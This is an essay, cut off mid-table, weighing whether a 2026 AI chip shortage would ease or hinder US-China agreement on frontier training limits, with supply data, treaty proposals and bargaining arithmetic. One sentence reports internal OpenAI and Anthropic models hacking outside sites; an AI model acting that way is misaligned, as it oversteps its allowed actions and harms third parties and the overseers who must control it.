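# Would a global compute shortage make international limits on frontier AI training easier to agree?

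## What a compute shortage is and what a training limit would restrict

A compute shortage is a period in which chipmakers cannot supply as many AI chips as their customers want. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips that very few firms can make. A training limit is an agreed restriction on frontier training, the training of the most capable AI models of the day. No states have agreed to one so far, but several research groups have drafted limits, most of which work by controlling chips. The chip supply therefore affects both what signatories would give up under a limit and how they could check one another's compliance.

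People who think about such agreements disagree about whether a shortage would make them easier or harder to reach. Some argue that a state gives up little by forgoing training runs it couldn't have found the chips for anyway. Others argue that scarcity makes governments compete for the remaining chips, and that governments competing this way are unlikely to agree to a treaty.

### Why frontier training takes so many chips

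Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, a little at a time, until the model's outputs improve. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and researchers give the size of a training run as its total number of FLOP, usually as a power of ten. The total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP per second of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

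AI chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, converts every other AI chip into H100-equivalents by comparing rated speeds. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If an H100 achieves half its rating in practice, it performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling in the proposals below, would then take one chip about 32,000 years, while 100,000 chips would finish in 116 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its draft treaty on the fact that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for.

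A FLOP total measures how much computation went into training a model, not how capable the model is. Better algorithms and data get more out of the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues expect a model trained with a given total some years from now to be more capable, potentially much more, than one trained with that total today. A fixed FLOP limit therefore allows more capable models as methods improve.

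AI chips come from a narrow supply chain. In each chip, logic dies do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory feeds them data, and advanced packaging joins the two. Making the dies, making the memory and packaging them are all chokepoints, meaning that so few firms can perform each step that whoever controls it controls the whole supply. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the think tank CNAS. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging with its CoWoS process. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

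### Tight market and supply stop

The word "shortage" covers two situations that a treaty negotiator should distinguish. In a tight market, chip output grows but demand grows faster. Prices rise and buyers queue, while the installed base (every AI chip already made and in use or in storage) keeps growing. In a supply stop, factories make few or no new advanced chips, so the installed base stops growing and slowly shrinks as chips fail. An argument that holds in one case can fail in the other. For example, the claim that nobody will have a much larger cluster next year anyway is close to true in a supply stop but plainly false in a tight market.

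Nor does a shortage have to fall on all states alike, and how it falls depends largely on its cause.

Demand alone produced a tight market in 2026. Such a shortage affects every buyer, though those with long contracts and plenty of money are affected least. A natural disaster could stop supply outright, because so much advanced chip fabrication is in Taiwan, where earthquakes are frequent. CNAS estimates that a new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so replacing plants wrecked by an earthquake might take roughly that long.

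A blockade of Taiwan, or a war over it, would disable the same plants, and someone would be to blame. China and the United States could both still make some chips. China has its own manufacturer, SMIC, and the United States has Intel and a first TSMC plant in Arizona that already produces chips one generation behind TSMC's 3-nanometre lines.

An export ban by a rival leaves world chip output roughly unchanged but redirects it, so the target has fewer chips and everybody else has more. A small example came in November 2026, when Chinese AI companies were losing remote access to Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, noted that the curbs on access might free chips for American laboratories in the short term.

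Two shortages of equal size can thus have very different effects on how rivals see each other. Whom each side blames will influence whether they can still negotiate.

### The shortage of 2026

In 2024 and 2025, the most common constraint on AI companies' expansion was electric power for data centres. CNAS reported that by May 2026 chip production had become the binding constraint, the input that determines how fast companies can expand.

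The causes of the shortage go back to the pandemic, when customers double-booked chip orders to secure supply. Manufacturers expanded to meet those orders, ended up with too much capacity, and lost money. TSMC and the big memory makers then spent less on new plants in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, just as ChatGPT's success set off a boom in demand. They are investing heavily now, but new plants take years to build, so output in 2026 still reflects the reduced spending of 2023.

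TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was roughly three times what the company could produce. Its lines for 3-nanometre chips, the generation used for the newest AI processors, were running at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run near or above 100 percent, in part because TSMC has put off maintenance. By May 2026 customers had reserved its next generation of capacity, at 2 nanometres, through 2028, as well as all the output of an Arizona plant where construction had not begun. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for extra capacity even from two large buyers, Nvidia and Broadcom.

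Memory is just as scarce, and the shortage affects other industries. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so shifting production towards AI takes more memory from phones and computers than it adds for AI. Some memory prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, reported on 7 November that graphics processors had also risen sharply in price as memory became scarcer.

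The evidence on packaging conflicts. CNAS cites SemiAnalysis, which called CoWoS capacity "tight but easing", but the same report says packaging reportedly forced forecasters to cut Google's expected 2026 output from four million AI chips to three million. Two months later, Wei still described the capacity as "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). The safest reading is that packaging had improved since 2023, when it was the worst bottleneck, but still had no spare capacity.

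TSMC CEO C.C. Wei told investors in April 2026 that supply would meet demand in 2027, but in June he told shareholders it would be "a long time" before the shortage ended (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*). Nvidia has indicated that production capacity for its products could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). It is paying its suppliers to expand, and *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) dates the additional supply to 2027 and 2028.

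TSMC's timetable is similar. On its October earnings call, the company said it had nearly 25 construction projects around the world (transcribed in Chinese in 张 2026, *台积电法说会*). A second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. The memory shortage could last longer, until 2030, according to the head of SK Hynix. AI chips need both logic and memory, so their shortage will end only when there is enough of both, although AI companies can keep outbidding phone makers for memory in the meantime.

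Late in the year, there were some signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the market for AI servers. Parekh reported at the end of November that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips. Rental prices overall were mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to 28 November, the price of the newer Blackwell model, the B300, fell to $10.85 an hour, while prices for the older B200 and the H100 rose.

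A few weeks of lower chip rental prices do not prove that the shortage is over, because rental prices concern chips already installed, while order books concern chips yet to be delivered. But the industry's booms have tended to end in gluts, and the number of significant memory makers has fallen from more than twenty in the 1990s to three. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, identifies overcapacity as a risk this time too. If treaty negotiations began during a shortage, a surplus could easily develop before they finished.

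### How much compute exists, and how fast it grows

Total compute is growing very fast, despite the talk of scarcity. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that the world's stock had grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A later Epoch estimate, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), covers the flow of new chips and found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The two figures are roughly comparable because the stock eventually grows at the same rate as additions to it, if that rate is steady. They suggest that growth has slowed, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) supports this, with growth of 2.6 times in compute capacity over the latest year.

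It is unclear how much of the slowdown the shortage explains, because You contrasts the slower pace with a surge in 2023 and dates it from 2024, when power was still the more common constraint. Either way, the shortage of 2026 is a tight market that is still growing very fast, not a freeze. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, three-fifths of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the installed base at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips worldwide" and credit Epoch AI, but that figure is almost certainly a count of H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that some 16 million of those were operating, since chips take about three months to go from sale to use. The unit matters because one modern chip can be worth several H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, for example,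 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google, which Epoch AI rates at 2 million H100-equivalents.

The figure is also out of date. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cites a newer Epoch count, from July 2026, of more than 60 very large data centres, which together represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of deployed AI compute. Dividing 12 million by 27 percent gives a world total of about 44 million. This is only approximate, because the count includes some sites still under construction. As a check, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would have grown to 35 to 40 million after seven months at a rate of 2.6 to 3.3 times a year. The installed base in mid-2026 was therefore probably about 35 to 45 million H100-equivalents, roughly double the figure being quoted.

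All of these are estimates that Epoch AI assembles from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. No government or treaty body keeps a register to check them against. The United States has received 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

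### What the proposed limits would restrict

Proposals for training limits differ in what they restrict. The most common kind caps the FLOP used in a single training run, which leaves a state free to own any number of chips and carry out any number of smaller runs. Others cap the total compute a state may hold or the speed of a single cluster of chips. A cap on chip production, the closest of these to a deliberate shortage, limits every use of chips, including running existing models for customers. A pause halts frontier training for a time and normally lets existing models stay in use.

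Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that four specify thresholds. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The table gives their figures, with cluster speeds also converted to H100-equivalents using the chip's 8-bit rating.

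| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on clusters faster than | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 5,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 50) |
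| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 50,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 500) |

The strict ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the two ends of that range are quite different policies. A ceiling of 10^24 would forbid developers from repeating training runs they have already done, since it is below the compute used for models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), as estimated by Scher and colleagues. A ceiling of 10^27 would allow runs about 200 times the size of those two.

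Limits on cluster speed can restrict training more than the accompanying ceilings on total FLOP. A cluster running continuously at Aguirre's maximum speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. At the maximum speed in *A Narrow Path*, the same run would take more than three years, so in practice the speed limit would constrain a developer under that plan long before the FLOP ceiling did.

The strictest of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than humans, built with anything like present methods, would lead to human extinction. Under its draft agreement, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every other country. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones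 would need neither. Any group of chips worth more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. A group small enough to avoid monitoring would need at least a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, even at its full rated speed. Coalition members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Because better algorithms would undermine any FLOP limit, the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

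"AI 2040: Plan A", published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario rather than a treaty text. The Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments declare their compute and suspend all new training runs while they negotiate, a pause that Semafor puts at a couple of years. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the plan, gives the fullest summary in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side may audit. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, when AI systems are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and spend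 roughly a decade using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay, notes that the plan's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that in their analysis the agreement has about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

Under Plan A, signatories keep building data centres at great speed, without rationing chips, but they restrain what happens inside them and deliberately slow the progress of algorithms. A commenter on the Project's announcement preferred a variant called "Plan A*", which would let algorithms improve and slow AI down by heavily restricting the supply of compute, creating a chip shortage by treaty. The commenter thought this could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years.

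## The case that scarcity makes limits easier to accept

An unplanned shortage could also help governments agree to limits. States would give up little by forgoing training runs they lack the chips for. The few companies that make AI chips already choose among their customers when chips run short, and governments could attach conditions to those choices. Slower AI development would also leave more time to negotiate, and the crisis that caused the shortage may give rival governments a reason to talk.

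Published support for these claims is uneven. Several authors argue that governments can restrain AI only while few companies and countries control the chip supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further and treats chip scarcity as an incentive to accept oversight. None of these authors makes the argument about what states give up by signing, which is reconstructed from ordinary bargaining logic, or claims that a chip shortage would allow more time for diplomacy.

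### What a state gives up by signing

A training limit costs a state only what it could otherwise have done. Let R be the largest run the state could manage without an agreement, and L the largest run the agreement allows. Then

cost of signing = V(R) − V(L)

where V is the value the state places on the model that a run of that size would produce. If R is no larger than L, the cost is zero. A shortage lowers R and leaves L where it was, so the cost falls.

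Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A state with plenty of chips could otherwise reach 5 × 10^27, ten times the limit, while a state held back by a shortage might reach only 10^27, twice the limit. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same value, v, then a state that signs loses v × log10(R/L), where R is the compute it could otherwise reach and L is the limit. In this example, the shortage reduces that loss from v to about 0.3v.

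The logarithm is a cautious choice. If value rose in direct proportion to compute, the same shortage would reduce the value lost to a limit by eight-ninths instead of seven-tenths. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) offers a loose parallel. It estimates how many known algorithmic innovations researchers could still have discovered under various caps on compute. On its logarithmic scale, doubling a cap makes relatively little difference. That finding concerns discoveries, though, and a government may value models quite differently.

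How much a shortage helps depends heavily on the ceiling. The table repeats the calculation for the ceilings in the published proposals.

| Ceiling on a run | Cost if the state could reach 5 × 10^27 | Cost if a shortage holds it to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 3.7v | 3.0v |
| 10^25 FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 2.7v | 2.0v |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the example above) | 1.0v | 0.3v |
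| 10^27 FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 0.7v | 0 |

In every row, the shortage reduces what a state gives up by 0.7v. That is the whole loss under the loosest ceiling but less than a fifth of it under the strictest. The argument is therefore strongest for ceilings close to what states could reach anyway, and it gives little support to the long halt that MIRI wants.

A ceiling on training also frees chips for other work, which is worth more in a shortage. CNAS describes AI companies short of compute that must choose between restricting customers' usage, raising prices, cutting research and training smaller models. Anthropic, for instance, tightened its usage limits on Claude at peak hours. Reducing a run from 10^27 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP would free about 139 million hours of H100 time, assuming the chips achieve half their rated speed. That is enough to run about 16,000 H100s for a year.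 Companies could sell this time to paying customers, because most proposed limits let them keep running existing models.

Some drawbacks of signing do not depend on chip supply. Scher and colleagues concede that signing their draft agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, burdening industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections. A shortage reduces the capabilities a state forgoes, but not what an inspector learns in a military data centre.

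A familiar idea in the study of economic pressure is that a demand must be small enough for the target state to grant. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, cites the security scholar William Norris's rule that no amount of economic pain moves a state off an interest it considers existential. Andrade blames the failure of American tariffs and export controls partly on demands that China could never have accepted, and argues for narrow AI safety rules instead. Andrade does not discuss a compute shortage, but one would make a training limit a smaller demand.

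In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, expects restraint to become more difficult as economies and armed forces come to depend on AI and as investors pay for data centres on the expectation of further progress. He does not discuss shortages either, but if he is right, anything that slows the building of data centres should also slow the increase in difficulty.

### Few suppliers, and they already ration

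An agreement needs some control over who receives new chips, which governments could exercise at the chokepoints. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the chokepoints using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

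| Step | Who performs it | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced logic dies | Mostly TSMC; Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge fabrication | no figure |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; the largest has about 57 percent | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90 percent | 8,100 |
| Building extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, 100 percent | 10,000 |
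| For comparison: cloud computing | The three largest firms have 63 percent | 1,410 |

AI chips come from fewer sellers than most other controlled goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, controls goods that have both civil and military uses. According to Belfield, each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that monitors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories. Belfield says an international chip registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

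The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that a verification system would need the consent of fewer parties. Koopmanschap and Barten go furthest, arguing that governments could halt chip production altogether as a last resort, and that nobody today could build a secret factory capable of making frontier chips.

All of this holds whether or not chips are scarce, but a shortage adds rationing. TSMC told shareholders in June that it would hold its prices stable despite the shortage, as Morales reported, so it has to choose among its customers. It reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when they pay less, according to CNAS, and it has turned others away. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) describes the company reallocating its most advanced capacity in September, with Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, getting more of the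 3-nanometre lines.

At a groundbreaking in Arizona in December, Wei told an audience that included the heads of Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm that he had no more chips to offer. He jokingly blamed the equipment makers, according to ETTV America's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠* (2026). Memory makers have relied more on raising prices, judging by last year's increases. But long-term contracts cover much of the capacity for both memory and logic, and CNAS notes that a buyer may find no extra capacity at any price.

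Governments could build on chipmakers' order books, which already record who will receive how many chips and when. Signatories could require buyers to register their chips, install them where inspectors can visit, and keep training runs below the agreed ceiling. Buyers that refused would lose their place in the queue.

Enforcing such a rule would cost the supplier little during a shortage, because another customer would buy the chips. In March 2026, for example, regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. CNAS reports that Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to newer chips that American companies had already ordered. In a glut, each refused order would be a lost sale, and suppliers would have good reason to lobby against the rule.

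Refusing to sell is also a much stronger threat than raising the price. Akimitsu points out that a scarce input often makes up only a small part of the final product's cost, so buyers can afford a price rise but cannot do without the input.

Belfield has worked out the fullest version of conditional access. He suggests that governments could let a company gather large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight, and he gives scarcity as part of the reason: "State-of-the-art AI chips are in short supply." Under his "Secure Chips Agreement," member states would likewise export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to comply with its safeguards, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. Belfield would start with a registry of chips, then add audits and on-chip security features, and only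 later withhold chips from countries that stay out of the agreement. He doubts that a country could avoid the restrictions by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within years or even months.

That supports the mechanism more than the conclusion that scarcity would make training limits easier to agree. Belfield's condition is that developers submit to safety oversight, which need not include a ceiling on training. He also thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. For the United States and China to limit training, the same suppliers would have to enforce a rule that both governments accepted.

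A larger group of authors argues that governments can restrain AI only while it has few suppliers and developers. Barnett calls the concentration of the supply chain "a governance asset" and wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it. Yoon et al. (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describe a "window of opportunity" that lasts only as long as advanced chipmaking stays concentrated, and note that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. Scher and colleagues warn that supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments delay an agreement. The essay in China Focus counts perhaps two dozen frontier developers in the two countries, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade restrictions on China had to cover in 2019.

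This argument is about concentration, which differs from scarcity because a single company can dominate a market and still have plenty to sell. But a shortage gives outsiders a reason to enter the market. CNAS, for example, mentions Elon Musk's plan to build his own chip factories. Someone who accepts the argument about concentration could therefore say that governments should sign an agreement during the shortage, before it attracts more suppliers.

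### Time to negotiate, and a reason to

In September 2026, before planned US-China talks on AI, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, from the Center for American Progress, argued that keeping AI under control required "not semiconductors, energy, or capital, but rather time". The think tank wanted the two governments to gain that time by agreeing to slow down. A chip shortage might provide some of that time without an agreement.

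By a rough calculation, if the largest training runs grow in step with the world's compute, they become ten times larger in 1.9 years when compute grows 3.3 times a year, and in 2.5 years when it grows 2.5 times a year. The slowdown that Epoch AI's figures suggest would therefore give diplomats about seven more months for each tenfold increase, even if the shortage caused all of it. A complete stop in the supply of new chips would give them far longer, unless developers could compensate by putting more of their existing chips into one run.

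Progress in algorithms would use up some of this time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, about two years of better algorithms would be worth a tenfold increase in compute. Better algorithms do not change the cost of signing in the formula above, because they improve the largest possible run and the largest permitted run by the same factor. But they could allow a state to reach dangerous capabilities during a shortage.

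Governments with time to negotiate also need a reason to do so. The Center for American Progress saw one in the incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites. It argued that the American and Chinese governments needed only to recognise that losing control of AI would hurt them both, not to trust each other. It also thought China's leaders probably worry more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than about their own companies.

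A shortage could have a similar effect if it came from a disaster that harmed both countries and that neither had caused. After an earthquake in Taiwan, for example, the US and China would each have to decide which uses of chips to prioritize, and their officials would have practical reasons to meet. *No More GPUs*, a 2022 article, called for a push for international cooperation if the chip supply collapsed, but it did not mention limits on training. The Center for American Progress was considering an AI safety crisis, so applying its argument to chips is again a reconstruction.

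A supply stop might also weaken a common objection to limits. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That objection would be weaker if China could not get the chips for a larger training run anyway.

### What the case assumes

The arithmetic assumes that a shortage reduces the largest training run a state can carry out, and does so to a similar degree for both rivals. It also assumes that governments judge what they would give up under a limit by what they could do during the shortage. A government that expects plentiful chips in two years will judge a ten-year treaty mainly by the eight years after the shortage ends.

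The argument also assumes that the value of a training run rises fairly smoothly with compute. If a run of 10^27 FLOP gave a state a decisive advantage that a run of 5 × 10^26 did not, the state could lose as much by halving its compute as by cutting it to a tenth.

A shortage reduces what a state gives up by signing a limit, but this makes the limit easier to accept only if the benefit of signing doesn't shrink too. Each state accepts a limit partly to restrain its rival, and a shortage already does that to some extent. The agreement therefore has to provide some further benefit, such as protection from a danger that even slightly larger training runs would create for everyone.

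Rationing would help only if the companies at the chokepoints and their governments applied the agreed rules even-handedly. Most of these companies are in the United States or in places aligned with it, so China would have to trust an allocation system run largely by its rival's partners. Signatories would also need to find and inspect enough of the chips already in use.

Finally, countries can agree on limits only if diplomacy survives whatever caused the shortage. Barnett expects that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomatic contact infeasible and increase the pressure on both to develop more advanced AI.

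## The case that shortage makes rivals race harder

Several American policy researchers see the same shortage as a reason for the United States to compete harder. They argue that when chip output is fixed, every chip a rival gets is one the United States goes without. A government that accepts this will hoard chips, and its rival may see the hoarding as preparation to win. These researchers write about exports rather than treaties, so applying their argument to training limits relies on an older theory of why states that want peace still arm against each other.

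### A chip sold is a chip forgone

In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would let China buy Nvidia's H200, a chip released in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's subsequent rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), requires exporters to certify that these sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

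The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that making new H200s for China would almost certainly take capacity from American customers. This happens when Chinese and American orders need the same input, the input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into chips for Americans. IFP found that all three conditions were met in 2026. The H200 uses the same kind of memory as Nvidia's newer B200, memory makers had sold out for the year, and American companies were waiting for B200s.

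An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 contains eight. If memory makers cannot produce any more, 100,000 new H200s for China mean 75,000 fewer B200s. A B200 is rated at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 at 1,979 trillion, so

compute lost ÷ compute gained = (6/8 × 4,500) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

The United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains, because the older H200 provides less computing power per stack of memory. IFP puts the ratio at nearly 2 if H200s displace AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 if they displace Microsoft's Maia 200.

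CNAS concludes that the shortage gives Washington "greater leverage and greater reason" to direct every chip to its highest-value use. It recommends that Washington restrict sales to China, act harder against smuggling, and let only approved chip designers buy high-bandwidth memory. It supports continued sales to allies, partly because American firms build most of the data centres that use exported chips. CNAS disputes the argument that limited sales to China would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, because Beijing is already spending billions on its own chips and selling chips does not by itself lock a customer in.

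CNAS favors using control over the compute supply as leverage to stay ahead. Governments could use the same control to enforce a treaty limiting training, and a shortage strengthens it for either purpose.

IFP's own evidence limits the displacement argument. Its displacement ratios are maximums that assume memory supply cannot expand, and they apply only to newly made chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting those would deprive American buyers. By early March 2026 Nvidia had made some 250,000 more. At IFP's maximum rate, these displaced about 190,000 B200s, or 430,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly 1 percent of the world's installed base in mid-2026.

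A ceiling on training runs would not itself move any chips to China, but displacement becomes a problem if China wants chips in return for signing. Looser export controls are an obvious offer for Washington to make, but in a shortage each unit of compute that China received in new H200s could deprive the United States of 1.7 units or more, depending on which chips the H200s displaced.

It is also unclear whether China would want that payment. Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong and has urged companies to use Chinese chips, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the licensed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If Beijing only wanted as much compute as possible right now, it would have let the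 H200s in. It seems willing to have less compute for a while to depend less on the United States, which is still a way of competing.

### Why each chip counts for more when supply stops

IFP counts compute in absolute terms, but the same number of chips matters more to a state that has few. Suppose, as before, that every multiplication of compute by a given factor adds the same value. Gains and losses can then be measured in doublings. If a leader holds L units of compute, a follower holds F, and d units pass from one to the other, then

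follower's gain = log2((F + d)/F)

leader's loss = log2(L/(L − d))

The table shows what happens when half a unit changes hands.

| When the half unit moves | Leader's and follower's stocks | Follower gains | Leader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 and 1 | 0.58 of a doubling | 0.07 |
| After both stocks double | 20 and 2 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| After both grow tenfold | 100 and 10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Chip stocks growing 2.5 times a year increase tenfold in about two and a half years, so in a tight market, a shipment that changes hands today soon matters much less. If supply stops, however, the half unit stays worth 0.58 of a doubling to the follower for as long as the chips work. Both sides then have more reason to buy, smuggle or seize chips, and to stop the other from doing so.

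*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between two nations, has a similar mechanism. When demand for AI exceeds a nation's capacity, the nation tries to acquire more capacity, and in an arms race its rival may try to prevent that. But in the model, scarcity can also last long enough to destroy demand, which would weaken the race.

Smuggling shows how much a follower will risk for chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite American restrictions. But those restrictions would encourage smuggling even if chips were plentiful, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of a worldwide shortage.

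The same arithmetic can also support a deal. In the first row of the table, the follower gains about eight times as much as the leader loses. When something is worth far more to the buyer than to the seller, the two can normally agree on a price. The leader could give up a few chips and ask for large concessions in return, such as inspections or a ceiling on training.

That works if the leader cares about how much compute it has. If it cares about how far ahead it is, the follower's gain counts as a further loss. The leader starts 3.3 doublings ahead, and the transfer cuts that lead by 0.66. If both sides had doubled their stocks first, the same transfer would have cut it by only 0.36. A leader that mainly wants to stay ahead will therefore guard its chips most closely in a supply stop.

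### When hoarding looks like preparation to win

A government might stockpile chips only to keep its hospitals, banks and armed forces running through a shortage, but its rival sees a growing stock of the equipment used to train frontier models. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this kind of problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he defined it as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe.

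Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With chips they look much the same, because a data centre that serves customers one month can often train a model the next.

Jervis illustrated the problem with a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, and then the others get nothing. If a hunter will starve without food that day, he may well leave even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. He is especially likely to leave if they are starving too.

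A small calculation shows how this applies to a training limit. Let p be the chance, in one state's judgement, that its rival will keep to the limit. The state should keep to it as well if

p × (value if both keep it) + (1 − p) × (value if only this state keeps it)

is at least as large as

p × (value if only this state breaks it) + (1 − p) × (value if both race)

The values below are invented, but they follow the order of preferences in the stag hunt.

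| Situation | Both keep the limit | Only this state breaks it | Both race | Only this state keeps it | Lowest p at which the state keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful chips | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67 percent |
| Shortage, if it only makes being cheated worse | 4 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 80 percent |
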